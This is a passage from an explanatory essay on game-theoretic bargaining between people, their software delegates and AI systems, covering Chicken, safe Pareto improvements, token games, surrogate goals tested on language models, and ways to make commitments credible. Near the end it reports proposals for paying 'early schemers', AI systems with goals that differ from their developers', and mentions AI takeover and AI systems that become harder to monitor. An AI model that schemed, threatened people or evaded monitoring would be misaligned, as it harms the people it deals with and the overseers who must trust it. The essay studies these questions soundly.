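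A reader of the sketch questioned this aim, arguing that if no procedure can avoid the loss, a mediator might as well reward complete honesty and accept that some deals will fail. One of the writers replied that the theorems assume perfectly rational traders, while real ones may be unable to work out when lying would benefit them. The writer also suggested adding parties and issues to the negotiation, but knew of no theorem showing that this would help.

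The reader's position seems stronger, especially for AI delegates. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof uses the fact that any result rational traders can reach by misleading each other can also be reached through a procedure in which honesty is their best policy. A mediator that allows lies can therefore do better only if the traders lie badly, and a capable delegate is likely to be better than its principal at calculating when a lie would help.

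### A delegate that gives way

A delegate can keep its principal's limit secret and still be easy to exploit if its code shows that it gives in to firm commitments. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs could use such commitments when they bargain.

The game of Chicken shows the danger. Suppose the person and the AI system share a disk, and each can either insist on most of the space or yield. If both insist, neither can use the disk.

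| | AI system yields | AI system insists |
|---|---|---|
| Person yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Person insists | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the delegate reads the AI system's program and chooses the best reply. If that program always insists, the best reply is to yield, which gives the person 1 instead of 0. An AI system that reads the delegate's code can predict this and submit such a program, so it gets 3 and the person gets 1. If both sides submitted programs that choose the best reply, neither would have a definite move.

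Being readable can help the person the delegate represents. If the delegate always insists and the AI system reads this before choosing, the system does best by yielding, and the person gets 3. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, but if both commit to insisting before reading each other's code, both get 0.

A less aggressive delegate could yield only to programs that yield to it, and insist against all others. An AI system that reads this rule gets 2 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so it yields. The rule fails against AI systems that insist whatever they read, perhaps because they committed earlier or can't understand the delegate's code. If a fraction f of AI systems are like this, the person averages 2(1 − f). A delegate that always yields gets 1 from everyone, so the conditional rule is better only when f is below one half.

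A side stands to lose more by refusing when a clash does more damage. If each side gets −10 when both insist, refusing is worthwhile only when fewer than one in 12 AI systems cannot adapt.

The delegate can reduce this loss by refusing only some of the time. With the payoffs in the table, an AI system that insists gets 3 when the delegate yields and 0 when it refuses. If the delegate refuses 40% of the time, the AI system averages 1.8 by insisting, less than the 2 it gets by yielding. When each side loses 10 in a clash, refusing 10% of the time is enough, because insisting then averages only 1.7. At that rate, the person averages −0.1 against an AI system that can't adapt, compared with −10 under strict refusal. The policy is better than always yielding unless nearly half of AI systems can't adapt. It works only if the AI system can verify that the delegate really chooses at random and that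 the person can't overrule it.

A negotiator can also exploit others by refusing to respond to pressure. Schlegel and Sun describe a rug buyer who offers $4,000 and a seller who asks for $10,000, although many prices in between would suit both. Either might be too stubborn ever to move, so even reasonable traders pretend to be, and both lose time. If the buyer visibly commits to forgetting how long the seller has held out, the seller gains nothing by waiting and accepts $4,000. In this example, only the buyer can make such a commitment. If both could, each might ignore the other's firmness and they might never agree.

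Some threats work only because the victims act separately. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a gang kills business owners who offer it too little money, so that later victims will pay more. One owner who ignores the gang's reputation may still be killed as a warning to others. If all the owners visibly commit to ignoring it, killing no longer influences anyone, and the gang accepts small payments. A company that supplies delegates to millions of people could give every delegate the same public policy of refusing threats. An AI system that expects to meet many of these delegates would then have less reason to threaten any of them.

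Two sides can share a policy and still disagree about what counts as a fair offer. In the disk-drive sale, suppose the delegate refuses anything below $80 and the AI system's program never pays more than $70. Each program resists exploitation by its own standard, but there is no sale and the two sides lose the entire $40. Safe Pareto improvements are one way to reduce the loss from such a clash.

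Refusing an offer only some of the time can also help. If the delegate knows that the AI system's limit is $100, it can accept $70 slightly less than two-thirds of the time. The AI system then gains just under $20 on average by offering $70, so it would do slightly better by paying $80. If it still offers only $70, the person gains about $6.67 on average instead of nothing. But the delegate can calculate the right probability only if it knows the AI system's limit, which the AI system has reason to hide.

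## Safe Pareto improvements between delegates

If the delegate insists on $80 for the disk drive and the AI system's program won't pay more than $70, both sides would be better off with a deal. They could try to agree on a compromise before sending their programs. But each side would judge a compromise against what would happen without it, and they may disagree about that.

In the shared disk example from the previous section, a side gets 3 by insisting while the other yields, but both get nothing if both insist. Suppose the person is 90% sure that the AI system will yield. The person then expects 2.7 from insisting, so they turn down an agreement to yield together, which would give each side 2. If the AI system is just as sure that the person will yield, it also expects 2.7. No agreement can give both sides 2.7, because their payoffs never add up to more than 4. If both act on their expectations,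 both insist and get nothing. Even a side that isn't confident has a reason to pretend that it is, since it can then ask for more.

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this disagreement. It changes how the two sides play so that each is at least as well off as before, however the original game would have gone. Neither side has to say what it expects. The idea is hardly needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because everyone agrees that both sides would defect by default, so a pact to cooperate is plainly better for both.

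### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced SPIs with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament (the principal) leaves the decision to a commission (its delegate) because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or not.

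| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both commissions raise one. That leaves only the top left corner of the table, which is a game of Chicken. If both countries demand the desert, they go to war and each gets a payoff of −3.

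To avoid this, the parliaments publicly instruct their commissions not to raise an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions face the same payoffs as before when choosing between demanding and refraining, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, both countries now send their leaders to claim the desert, and each gets 1 instead of −3. All other outcomes are worth the same as before.

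Suppose each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the equilibrium when both randomize. The chance of war is then 1 in 16, and each country averages 0.75. With the new instructions, each averages 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds, because the instructions can't leave either country worse off whatever the odds are.

Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones. Otherwise its commission raises an army and demands the desert, so a country that deviates gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that every SPI can occur in a program equilibrium of this kind, as long as default play gives each player at least their threat point. The arrangement resembles CliqueBot, except that the programs can contain the command "play this game as well as you can", so nobody has to write down a strategy in advance.

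### What the delegates have to do

The argument relies on three assumptions:

- Delegates never choose a dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does. Removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
- Delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if each player's payoffs in one equal their payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.
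- The instructions are credible. Each side can see the other's instructions, and the delegates have to follow them.

Game theorists commonly make the first assumption, that delegates don't choose dominated actions, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that it usually fails if the delegates can make further commitments or play repeatedly. For example, two AI delegates that read each other's code and cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma both choose a dominated action. The principals therefore have to stop their delegates from making new deals after instructing them.

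The second assumption can fail if labels influence the choice. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, and "send the army" may feel different from "send the leader" even when the payoffs match. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects the choice belongs in the description of the game. A simple program can satisfy the assumption by ignoring the labels and rescaling the payoffs before choosing, but a language model that reads a description in words is not guaranteed to satisfy it.

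Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) show in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* that the same reasoning helps an outsider who decides which game others will play. For example, a platform for AI delegates could sometimes tell that one set of rules is better for everyone than another without predicting what the delegates would do under either.

People could not carry out the Demand Game's SPI themselves. A principal can tell a delegate to treat a clash as worth −3, but people can't make themselves believe that when they know a clash is really worth 1. Demanding would therefore be better for them whatever the other side did. It yields 1 instead of 0 against a demand and 2 instead of 1 against a side that refrains. If both sides reason this way, both demand and get 1. A side that would otherwise have won the desert then gets 1 instead of 2, so the change is no longer safe.

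Sometimes only one side needs a delegate that others can read. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource and each chooses between two projects. The first robot always has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second guards it, which slows them both down. The first robot's owner can bind it not to steal, and to choose between projects as if its payoffs were still those in the middle column.

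| Projects chosen (first robot, second robot) | First robot steals, second guards | First robot can't steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2, 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both owners are better off no matter which projects the robots choose. The second owner doesn't have to bind anyone, and could make the choice in person after reading the first robot's instructions. A person therefore needs a delegate if they are the side tempted to steal, but not if the AI system is.

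One objection is that the first owner could instead commit the first robot to project 2 and collect 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other side may refuse to go along, either out of a sense of fairness or to protect a reputation for resisting pressure. An SPI puts no such pressure on the other side, so these reasons for refusing don't apply.

### A clash settled with payments

The Demand Game needs delegates that act on false payoffs. A token game avoids this. Both sides first commit to a rule that turns each pair of symbolic moves into real actions, and then each side announces a move. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players and illustrates the result with a version of Chicken. Here the person chooses a row and the AI system chooses a column.

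| | AI system dares | AI system swerves | AI system concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Person swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The AI system would never concede by default, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6. The two sides can use this extra value to improve every outcome they might otherwise have reached. The token game changes each payoff v to 0.5v + 2.5, which moves it halfway towards 5.

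| Tokens (person, AI system) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the two sides actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery has both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The AI system concedes and the person pays it 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The AI system concedes and the person pays it 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The AI system concedes and the person pays it 4 |

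A clash has to stay this bad, even though the AI system could concede and the person could pay it 4, because the two sides must play as they did before. If a clash gave each side 4, daring would always be the better choice. In the original game, a side loses 10 by daring if the other dares and gains 2 if the other swerves. In the token game, these amounts are halved to 5 and 1, so the decision is the same. In either game, daring is the better choice only if the other side dares less than one time in six.

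If each side dares one time in six, its average payoff rises from about 2.67 to 3.83. A person who is certain of winning gets 5 with or without the token game, so they gain nothing from it but have no reason to object.

### When an improvement exists

Payments make an SPI possible if no outcome that the sides might reach by default has the highest possible total payoff. The example meets this condition, because the default outcomes total at most 6 and conceding produces a total of 8.

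If some default outcomes already have the highest total, their payoffs can't change, because raising one side's payoff would lower the other's. A player's payoffs must also all change by the same linear rule, so if two of them stay fixed, all of them do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that an SPI then exists only if some player gets the same payoff in all the highest-total outcomes, and that payoff is the player's highest or lowest but not their only possible one. Even then, the SPI may benefit only one side.

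The shared disk fails this test. Three of its four outcomes have a total of 4, and each side's payoff in them is 3, 2 or 1. Payments alone therefore can't produce an SPI, but an outside buyer can help:

1. The two sides agree that if both announce "insist", they will share the disk peacefully, which is worth 2 to each, and pay the whole 4 to whoever holds a certain contract.
2. They sell this contract to an outsider and split the price.
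3. They announce their tokens and act accordingly.

A clash still leaves each side with 0, apart from its share of the price, so neither has a reason to change how often it insists. In the equilibrium where each side insists half the time, a clash happens one time in four and the contract is worth 1. If the buyer pays 1 for it, the two sides' average total rises from 3 to 4, the highest total possible in the game. The buyer must have no influence on the players, and the players shouldn't learn the price until they have announced their tokens, since they could infer from it what the buyer expects them to do. For the buyer, the contract is an ordinary bet. The method works in almost every game where the total payoff can vary.

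Players can also commit to burning money, which means destroying part of their own payoff. This makes a few more SPIs possible, but in two-player games that have no token-game SPI without it, burning money can benefit only one side.

To see how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with three to nine actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games in which both sides could gain |
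|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome | 8% | 8% |
| Delegates with false payoffs | 6% | 6% |
| Delegates with false payoffs, plus payments | 12% | 12% |
| Token game | 9% | 8% |
| Token game with money burning | 11% | 8% |
| Token game with payments | 46% | 13% |

Token games with payments look far better than the other methods in the middle column, but in 33% of all the games only one side could gain from them. The other side loses nothing by agreeing, but it can hold out for a favour in return. Random payoffs are also a poor model of real negotiations, so these percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often a person and an AI system would find an SPI.

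Two sides can also disagree about which SPI to use. In the payments example, they could add 1 to every payoff instead of moving each one halfway towards 5. A side that expects to win would prefer adding 1, because it would get 6 instead of 5. A side that fears a clash would prefer the halfway move, because a clash would give it −2 instead of −8. SPIs were supposed to make the sides' different expectations about the default irrelevant, but here those expectations cause a new dispute. The stakes are lower, because either choice is better than the original game.

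### Promises that others can check afterwards

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can check by watching the players' actions. In their main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by announcement. A country that claims everything risks international outrage, so by default both claim only the disputed part. If both announce their claims, they get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they get −10 each.

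If both countries claimed the whole seaway and only one sent its navy, the payoffs would be 8 and −1. The total of 7 is more than the countries can get by default. They can use this outcome in a token game that changes each payoff v to 0.6v + 2, so that 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2 and 5 stays the same. To give one country 5 and the other 2, they hold a lottery in which the first country gets the 8 two times in three. The formula changes the payoff from a clash of navies to −4, although the paper's table prints −5.5. The countries can produce the −4 by tossing a coin between peaceful announcements and a naval clash.

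The countries write their tokens on paper, reveal them together and use public random numbers for the lottery. Anyone can then see whether each country does what it promised, and one that doesn't can be punished by a court or lose its good reputation. Nobody has to know how either country chose its token. Sauerberg and Oesterheld stress this advantage because checking that a representative really follows altered payoffs takes a great deal of insight into how it makes decisions. They consider such insight unattainable when people make the decisions in their minds.

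So a person could play a token game without a readable delegate. The person actually receives the payoffs attached to the tokens, so they have a self-interested reason to play the token game as they would have played the original.

Someone still has to enforce the promise, and no one does in a one-shot game between a person and an AI system. In the payments example, the AI system concedes, leaving the person with 8, and a selfish person would keep all of it. A deposit that the person loses whenever they break the agreement can solve this. A person gains at most 5 by refusing to pay, and 10 by swerving when the lottery assigns "dare" to both sides, so a deposit slightly above 10 is enough.

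A short program could hold the deposits, run the lottery and make the payments. The AI system would have to read that program, but not whatever chose the person's token. This is much easier for the person than sending a readable negotiator, because the program doesn't need judgement or knowledge of what the person wants. As with any deposit, the arrangement covers only actions that others can observe.

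A person who chooses the tokens in private also gives up some opportunities for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 paper shows that if both players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, and commit to act on that information, an SPI exists whenever default play could end in an outcome that leaves room for improvement. A person can't prove what they would have done, but the AI system can run a readable delegate's code to find out what the delegate would have done.

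### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, design programs that use this ability. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default and works in three steps:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
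3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out the improvement. Otherwise it follows its default.

In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first principal values the first time slot at 3 and the second at 1, and the second principal values them the other way round. Both value a third slot at 1 and not meeting at 0. If each principal believes that the other will probably give way to a firm demand, both send programs that insist on their own favourite slot, and they never meet. If both instead send renegotiation programs that propose the third slot after such a clash, each gets 1.

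A principal might worry that a willingness to renegotiate will encourage the other side to bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume players are certain this won't happen. More exactly, players are certain that if the two programs fail to renegotiate, each will treat the other just as it would treat the other's default. Under this assumption, replacing a program with one that renegotiates can never hurt. If players also prefer renegotiation when their expected payoffs are equal, they will always choose it, even if their beliefs about each other are wrong.

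The programs still have to propose the same improvement. To make this easier, each can announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and a fixed rule picks one from the overlap. Each program's set may depend on the other program. Under similar assumptions, players will accept enough outcomes to guarantee each of them their "Pareto meet minimum", the lowest payoff that the player gets in any efficient outcome. This is roughly what they would get by conceding everything. Each side can safely offer the other this much after a clash, because the other could have had the same payoff by giving in and so gains nothing by provoking a clash.

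With the shared disk, the guarantee is 1 for each side, which is what a side gets by yielding when the other insists. The programs could deliver it after a clash by tossing a coin to decide whether to share the disk or leave it idle. In the disk-drive sale, the guarantee is worth nothing, because a seller who concedes everything sells at their own limit of $60 and gains no more than they would without a sale. The programs may still agree on a price, but the theorem doesn't ensure it. The guarantee is therefore most useful when a clash does real damage, and DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players might not get more than the guarantee.

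The Center on Long-Term Risk, where the three researchers work, lists several gaps in this result. The theory assumes that players commit simultaneously, although the group's unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not depend on this. Some players might base their demands on rough facts about the other side, such as whether it uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder if it does. The published program also offers its fallback even to programs that raised their demands because of the offer. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but the group has not yet confirmed it.

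### Bolder demands when a clash is cheap

An SPI makes conflict less harmful, which can tempt a principal to demand more. Suppose the person and the AI system are the two countries in the Demand Game, and each would by default demand the desert a quarter of the time. They adopt the SPI, but the person secretly tells their delegate to demand every time. The person's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.75, and the AI system's falls to 0.25, below the 0.75 it would have got without the SPI. An AI system that expects this will refuse to adopt the SPI.

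The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that might reassure the other side. "Participation independence" means that a side makes the same demands whether or not the other takes part in the SPI. "Foreknowledge independence" means that it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part.

The AI system can verify the first condition by reading the delegate's code and checking how it responds to programs that don't take part. The second is harder to verify when the principal is human. The person might have told the delegate to demand 50% of some resource, but raised this to 60% because they expected an SPI to make any conflict less damaging. The finished code demands 60% from everyone and shows neither the change nor the reason for it, which exists only in the person's mind. Researchers disagree about whether the other side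 should insist on the second condition.

The person can reduce the problem by settling the SPI first and then letting the delegate decide what to demand. A delegate that treats a clash as worth −3 has no reason to become bolder. But the delegate must actually treat clashes this way, and it must not become softer either.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can act on a surrogate goal when someone threatens them. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a person's business unless the person leaves the local market. The person can give their delegate the surrogate goal of caring as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if the delegate refuses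 to give in, the person isn't harmed. The delegate has to give in to both threats equally often, because if it gives in less often to the harmless one, the rival will go back to the harmful one.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with a harmful threat and a harmless substitute that would be equally burdensome for the threatener to carry out. Simply telling a model about the surrogate goal worked poorly. Extra training worked much better, and so did a procedure that split the task into three separate prompts. The first prompt is for detecting a substitute threat, the second for rewriting it as the corresponding harmful one, and the third for responding to the rewritten version. The third prompt doesn't reveal that the real threat is harmless, so that fact can't make the response bolder. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

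The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so newer models may follow the plain instruction better. The three-prompt procedure has another advantage for a readable delegate, because the AI system can inspect the code that connects the prompts, but it would still have to test how often the model gives in.

### Recall after disarming

With some SPIs, the AI system can accept only a much smaller chance of recall than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it could accept just under one half. In the Demand Game, the AI system gives up its army. If a person then overrules their delegate and raises an army, the person gets 5 and the AI system gets −5. If both sides would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, the SPI raises the AI system's average payoff by only 0.25, from 0.75 to 1, while a successful recall lowers its payoff by 6. The AI system should therefore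 take part only if the chance of recall is below about 4%.

The payments example is less fragile. If each side dares one time in six, the AI system's average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. If the person refuses to pay, the system gets about 0, so it can accept up to a 30% chance of refusal. A program that collects the largest possible payment in advance removes that risk. A person can therefore make an SPI credible more easily with payments than with disarming, provided they can afford the deposit.

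### The wrong payoffs

An SPI is safe only for the payoffs used to derive it. Suppose the person's delegate believes that having the AI system concede is worth 8 to the person when it is actually worth 6, but all the other payoffs are correct. The table shows what the person gets in the payments example.

| Tokens (person, AI system) | Without the SPI | With the SPI, as the delegate expects | With the SPI, in reality |
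|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Average if each side dares one time in six | 2.67 | 3.83 | 1.89 |

The person still gains when both sides dare, but loses in two of the other three cases and breaks even in the third. On average, the supposed improvement leaves them 0.78 worse off. The AI system gets everything it was promised, so it has no reason to point out the mistake. A delegate could easily make an error of this size after a short interview.

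Under this SPI, a person who would have won the top payoff of 5 gets exactly 5, so they lose out if the delegate has overestimated the value of the concession even slightly. Adding 1 to every payoff instead would mean they lose out only if the error is greater than 1. If the delegate's figures were right, the average gain would be 1 instead of 1.17, but each side would still lose 8 in a clash.

Payments cause a further difficulty for people. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer any amount and that each unit is worth the same to the giver and the receiver. But $5,000 might mean little to a company that runs an AI system and a great deal to a person with few savings. Changes that are equal in dollars may then alter the structure of the game for the person and give them reason to play it differently.

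The person can check whether an SPI is safe without assigning exact values to outcomes. They only need to compare each outcome with its replacement, for example by asking whether they would rather share the disk or have all of it and pay $40. The payments example requires four such comparisons. The Demand Game requires only one, because the SPI changes only the clash, and almost anyone can say that they prefer a peaceful dispute to a war.

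## Other ways for an unreadable person to be believed

Token games show that a person can sometimes make a credible deal without being readable, because others can check afterwards what the person did. Before software existed, people also bargained with strangers, watching each other's faces and turning to courts when a deal went wrong. If methods like these also work with an AI system, the person may not need a delegate.

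### Partly readable people

People can often predict what others will do, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes them as at least "translucent". The philosopher David Gauthier based an argument for cooperation on this predictability. He distinguished a "straightforward maximizer", who breaks an agreement whenever that pays, from a "constrained maximizer", who keeps agreements with people who seem likely to keep theirs. If everyone could see which kind each person was, constrained maximizers would get 2 from each other in the running example, and straightforward maximizers would always get 1. Koons (1994) summarizes the argument that partial readability might be enough, because others are more likely to take someone for a constrained maximizer if the person is one.

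How well does the AI system have to read the person? Suppose its program defects if the person seems to be planning to defect and cooperates otherwise. It catches a planned defection with probability α and wrongly suspects an honest person with probability f.

- A person who cooperates gets 2, or 0 if the AI system wrongly suspects them, an average of 2(1 − f).
- A person who defects gets 3, or 1 if the AI system catches them, an average of 3 − 2α.

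Cooperating is at least as good for the person when

α − f ≥ ½

If the AI system never suspects an honest person, it only has to catch half of all planned defections. If it is equally likely to suspect an honest person and to miss a planned defection, it has to be right three times in four. The required accuracy rises with the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. If that payoff were 11 instead of 3, the AI system would have to catch 90% of planned defections even if it never suspected an honest person.

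Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, derive a similar condition for two firms that can sue each other. A lawsuit earns a firm a small reward r and costs its rival a penalty p. Each firm discusses its plans with its board, and a planned lawsuit leaks with probability ε, in which case the rival sues too. Neither firm sues if pε is greater than r. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, the game is the running example with 2 subtracted from every payoff, and the chance of a leak has to be above one half to deter a lawsuit. Unlike a player in a program game, each firm only has to believe that its rival might find out.

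The person may also doubt that the AI system will cooperate with honest people. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) call the probability that it will β, and they leave out false suspicions. If a player gives up c to cooperate and the other side gains b, cooperating is rational when αβb ≥ c, where α is the probability that the AI system catches a planned defection. In the running example, b is 2 and c is 1, so αβ must be at least 0.5. If β is 0.8, the AI system has to catch at least 62.5% of planned defections.

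Strictly speaking, α and β are the person's beliefs. Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments over a computer, where nobody can see anyone's face. They argue that people bring to the experiment a belief that others can read them, which makes sense in everyday life. An AI system could benefit from this belief even if it reads people badly, but it can't see how strongly a particular person holds it.

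Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) tested how well people read each other by letting groups of three talk for 30 minutes before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma for payoffs of $0 to $3. The players predicted each other's choices better than chance, even though they knew the game was coming and anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem trustworthy. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies and analyses them together with three earlier ones, for a total of about 700 participants. One of the new studies found no effect, but the combined data confirmed the original result.

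Doing better than chance is a low standard, though. If 70% of people cooperate, a reader who always predicts cooperation is right 70% of the time but never catches a defector, so α − f is zero. Sparks and colleagues also suspect that many participants thought their choices might affect later encounters, so the games may not have felt one-shot. The participants also met face to face, and a person dealing with an AI system by text reveals much less.

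Even if the AI system reads an intention correctly, the person can change it before acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention when ignoring it would bring a higher payoff. It describes conditional strategies as more convincing for agents that people design to play for them. The economist Robert Frank (1987) offers an answer that doesn't require a designed agent. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, he points out that a blush may expose a lie, but a reputation for blushing can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. In the running example, a person whose guilt over defecting would lower their payoff by more than 1 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. The AI system then has to recognize a lasting trait, which is harder to drop than a plan.

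Philosophers have also found gaps in Gauthier's argument. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, notes that if two people each cooperate only when they expect the other to, they may both fail to cooperate, even if each can see what kind of person the other is. According to Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, the argument may apply only to one person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Both objections are weaker when the other side is an AI system with a fixed, readable program, because the person can see its rule and respond to it. But the AI system gets a payoff of 3 every time it wrongly suspects a person who cooperates, so someone has to check that nobody has deliberately made its program too suspicious.

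### Contracts, trustees and promises

A court judges what people did, so it doesn't need to read their minds. As with a bond, the damages a selfish person expects to pay for defecting must exceed the 1 they would gain.

An enforceable contract works for ordinary business. If a company owns the AI system that rents the disk space, the company can sue the person for breach. But few companies would go to court over $120, and an AI system that acts for itself can't sue, because it isn't a legal person.

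Some recent proposals try to get around that obstacle in deals between AI companies and AI systems whose goals may differ from the companies' own. The AI system works safely and usefully now in return for later payment, so it bears the risk that the company won't pay.

*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025), written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes a foundation whose trustees represent the AI systems. The AI company donates money for a particular system, which decides with the trustees how to spend it, within the law and without endangering humanity. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow for years, until better tools can show from stored records whether the AI system kept its side of the deal. The AI system then has to trust the foundation more than the company. Existing law may not bind such trustees firmly, so the proposal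 also relies on choosing trustees who care about the mission.

Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a scheme that asks less of the law, and credits its core to the law professor Gabriel Weil:

1. The AI system names several people it trusts, preferably in different countries.
2. The company signs an ordinary contract with each of them. They publicly recommend that AI systems work for the company. In return, the company pays them if the AI system does what it agreed to do and would spend the money acceptably.
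3. Each of them promises the AI system to spend the money as it asks. If the company refuses to pay and they win a settlement in court, they will spend that as it asks too.

Courts routinely enforce contracts like those in step 2, but they can't enforce the promises in step 3. On Nardo's scale, giving AI systems the right to sue relies most on the courts, Weil's scheme relies most on particular people, and the foundation is in between.

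Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company pays, willingly or under a court order, and an 80% chance that the trusted person keeps their promise. The AI system then gets its reward 72% of the time. With the payoffs of the running example, it averages 1.44 by cooperating, compared with 1 from mutual defection. If the overall chance were 25%, the company would have to promise a payoff above 4, instead of 2, to make cooperating better than mutual defection. Stastny and colleagues agree that a larger reward can make up for doubts about payment, but warn that a very high offer may be harder to believe.

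Readers of Nardo's post doubted that courts would be much use. One argued that if the company broke its contract, AI systems would probably take over before a court could settle the dispute. Nardo concedes in the post that the legal system might not survive a seizure of power or an extinction event. Choosing people in different countries doesn't help if all the courts fail together. Another reader thought an AI system would have good reason to doubt that human judges would treat its representative fairly.

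Most of the replies take the decision away from the courts. One reader suggested that the company pay an escrow agent at the start, so that the trusted people only have to judge whether the AI system has earned the money and are not tempted to keep it. The company would have to tie up its money, although an index fund could hold it. Another reader would leave disputes to a future superintelligence that shares human values, and Stastny and colleagues consider something similar. That helps only if such a system comes to exist and honours the old agreement.

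Nardo came to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and little from legal or cryptographic mechanisms. The AI system then has to judge character, as in Gauthier's argument, but it has more evidence than a person's face. Nardo notes that its training data contain much evidence of human credibility, which would be hard to fake.

But that evidence is mixed. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that human honour evolved among people who dealt with each other repeatedly, and that it often fails across large differences in power. For example, European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. An AI system that a company can switch off is in a similarly weak position while waiting for a payment due years later.

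The AI system also needs to know that the contract exists. A company that controls everything the system sees could show it a forgery. Nardo has no full solution, but thinks forgery is harder when the AI system can browse the internet and talk to people, because faking a video call with a trusted person takes more work than faking an email. This access also makes the AI system harder to monitor.

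### An arbitrator that both sides build

A very capable AI system might be able to tell whether people mean what they say before they act, whereas courts judge their actions afterwards. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä's survey of how advanced AI systems might make credible commitments, describes an arbitrator of this kind. AI systems that can't read each other jointly build another system with far more computing power than any of them has. Because they build it together, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased it. The arbitrator only judges whether a commitment is sincere, using evidence such as an agent's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. It doesn't punish anyone or take over their resources, as the machine in Dai's game does.

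Leskelä mainly considers commitments between AI systems, but an arbitrator could study a person in the same way, which would in effect make the person more translucent. To support cooperation in the running example, it would have to flag insincere people at least 50 percentage points more often than sincere ones. The person would also have to trust a system that they can't understand and that the other side helped to build.

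Leskelä doubts that such a system would be affordable. Nobody could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and years of research haven't fully explained a worm with 302 neurons. An arbitrator may therefore need an enormous advantage over the minds it judges. In the running example, the two sides together gain only 2 by cooperating instead of defecting, so a judgement that costs more than 2 isn't worth paying for. The cost might be bearable if the arbitrator handles many deals, or if AI systems need it only during an unstable early period, as Leskelä suggests.

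A sincere person can also change their mind later, and the arbitrator judges only what the person means at the time. But using an arbitrator has one advantage over simple automatic devices, which can be used for threats as easily as for offers. Leskelä points out that the target of a threat has no reason to help verify it, so a method that needs both sides' help favours cooperation.

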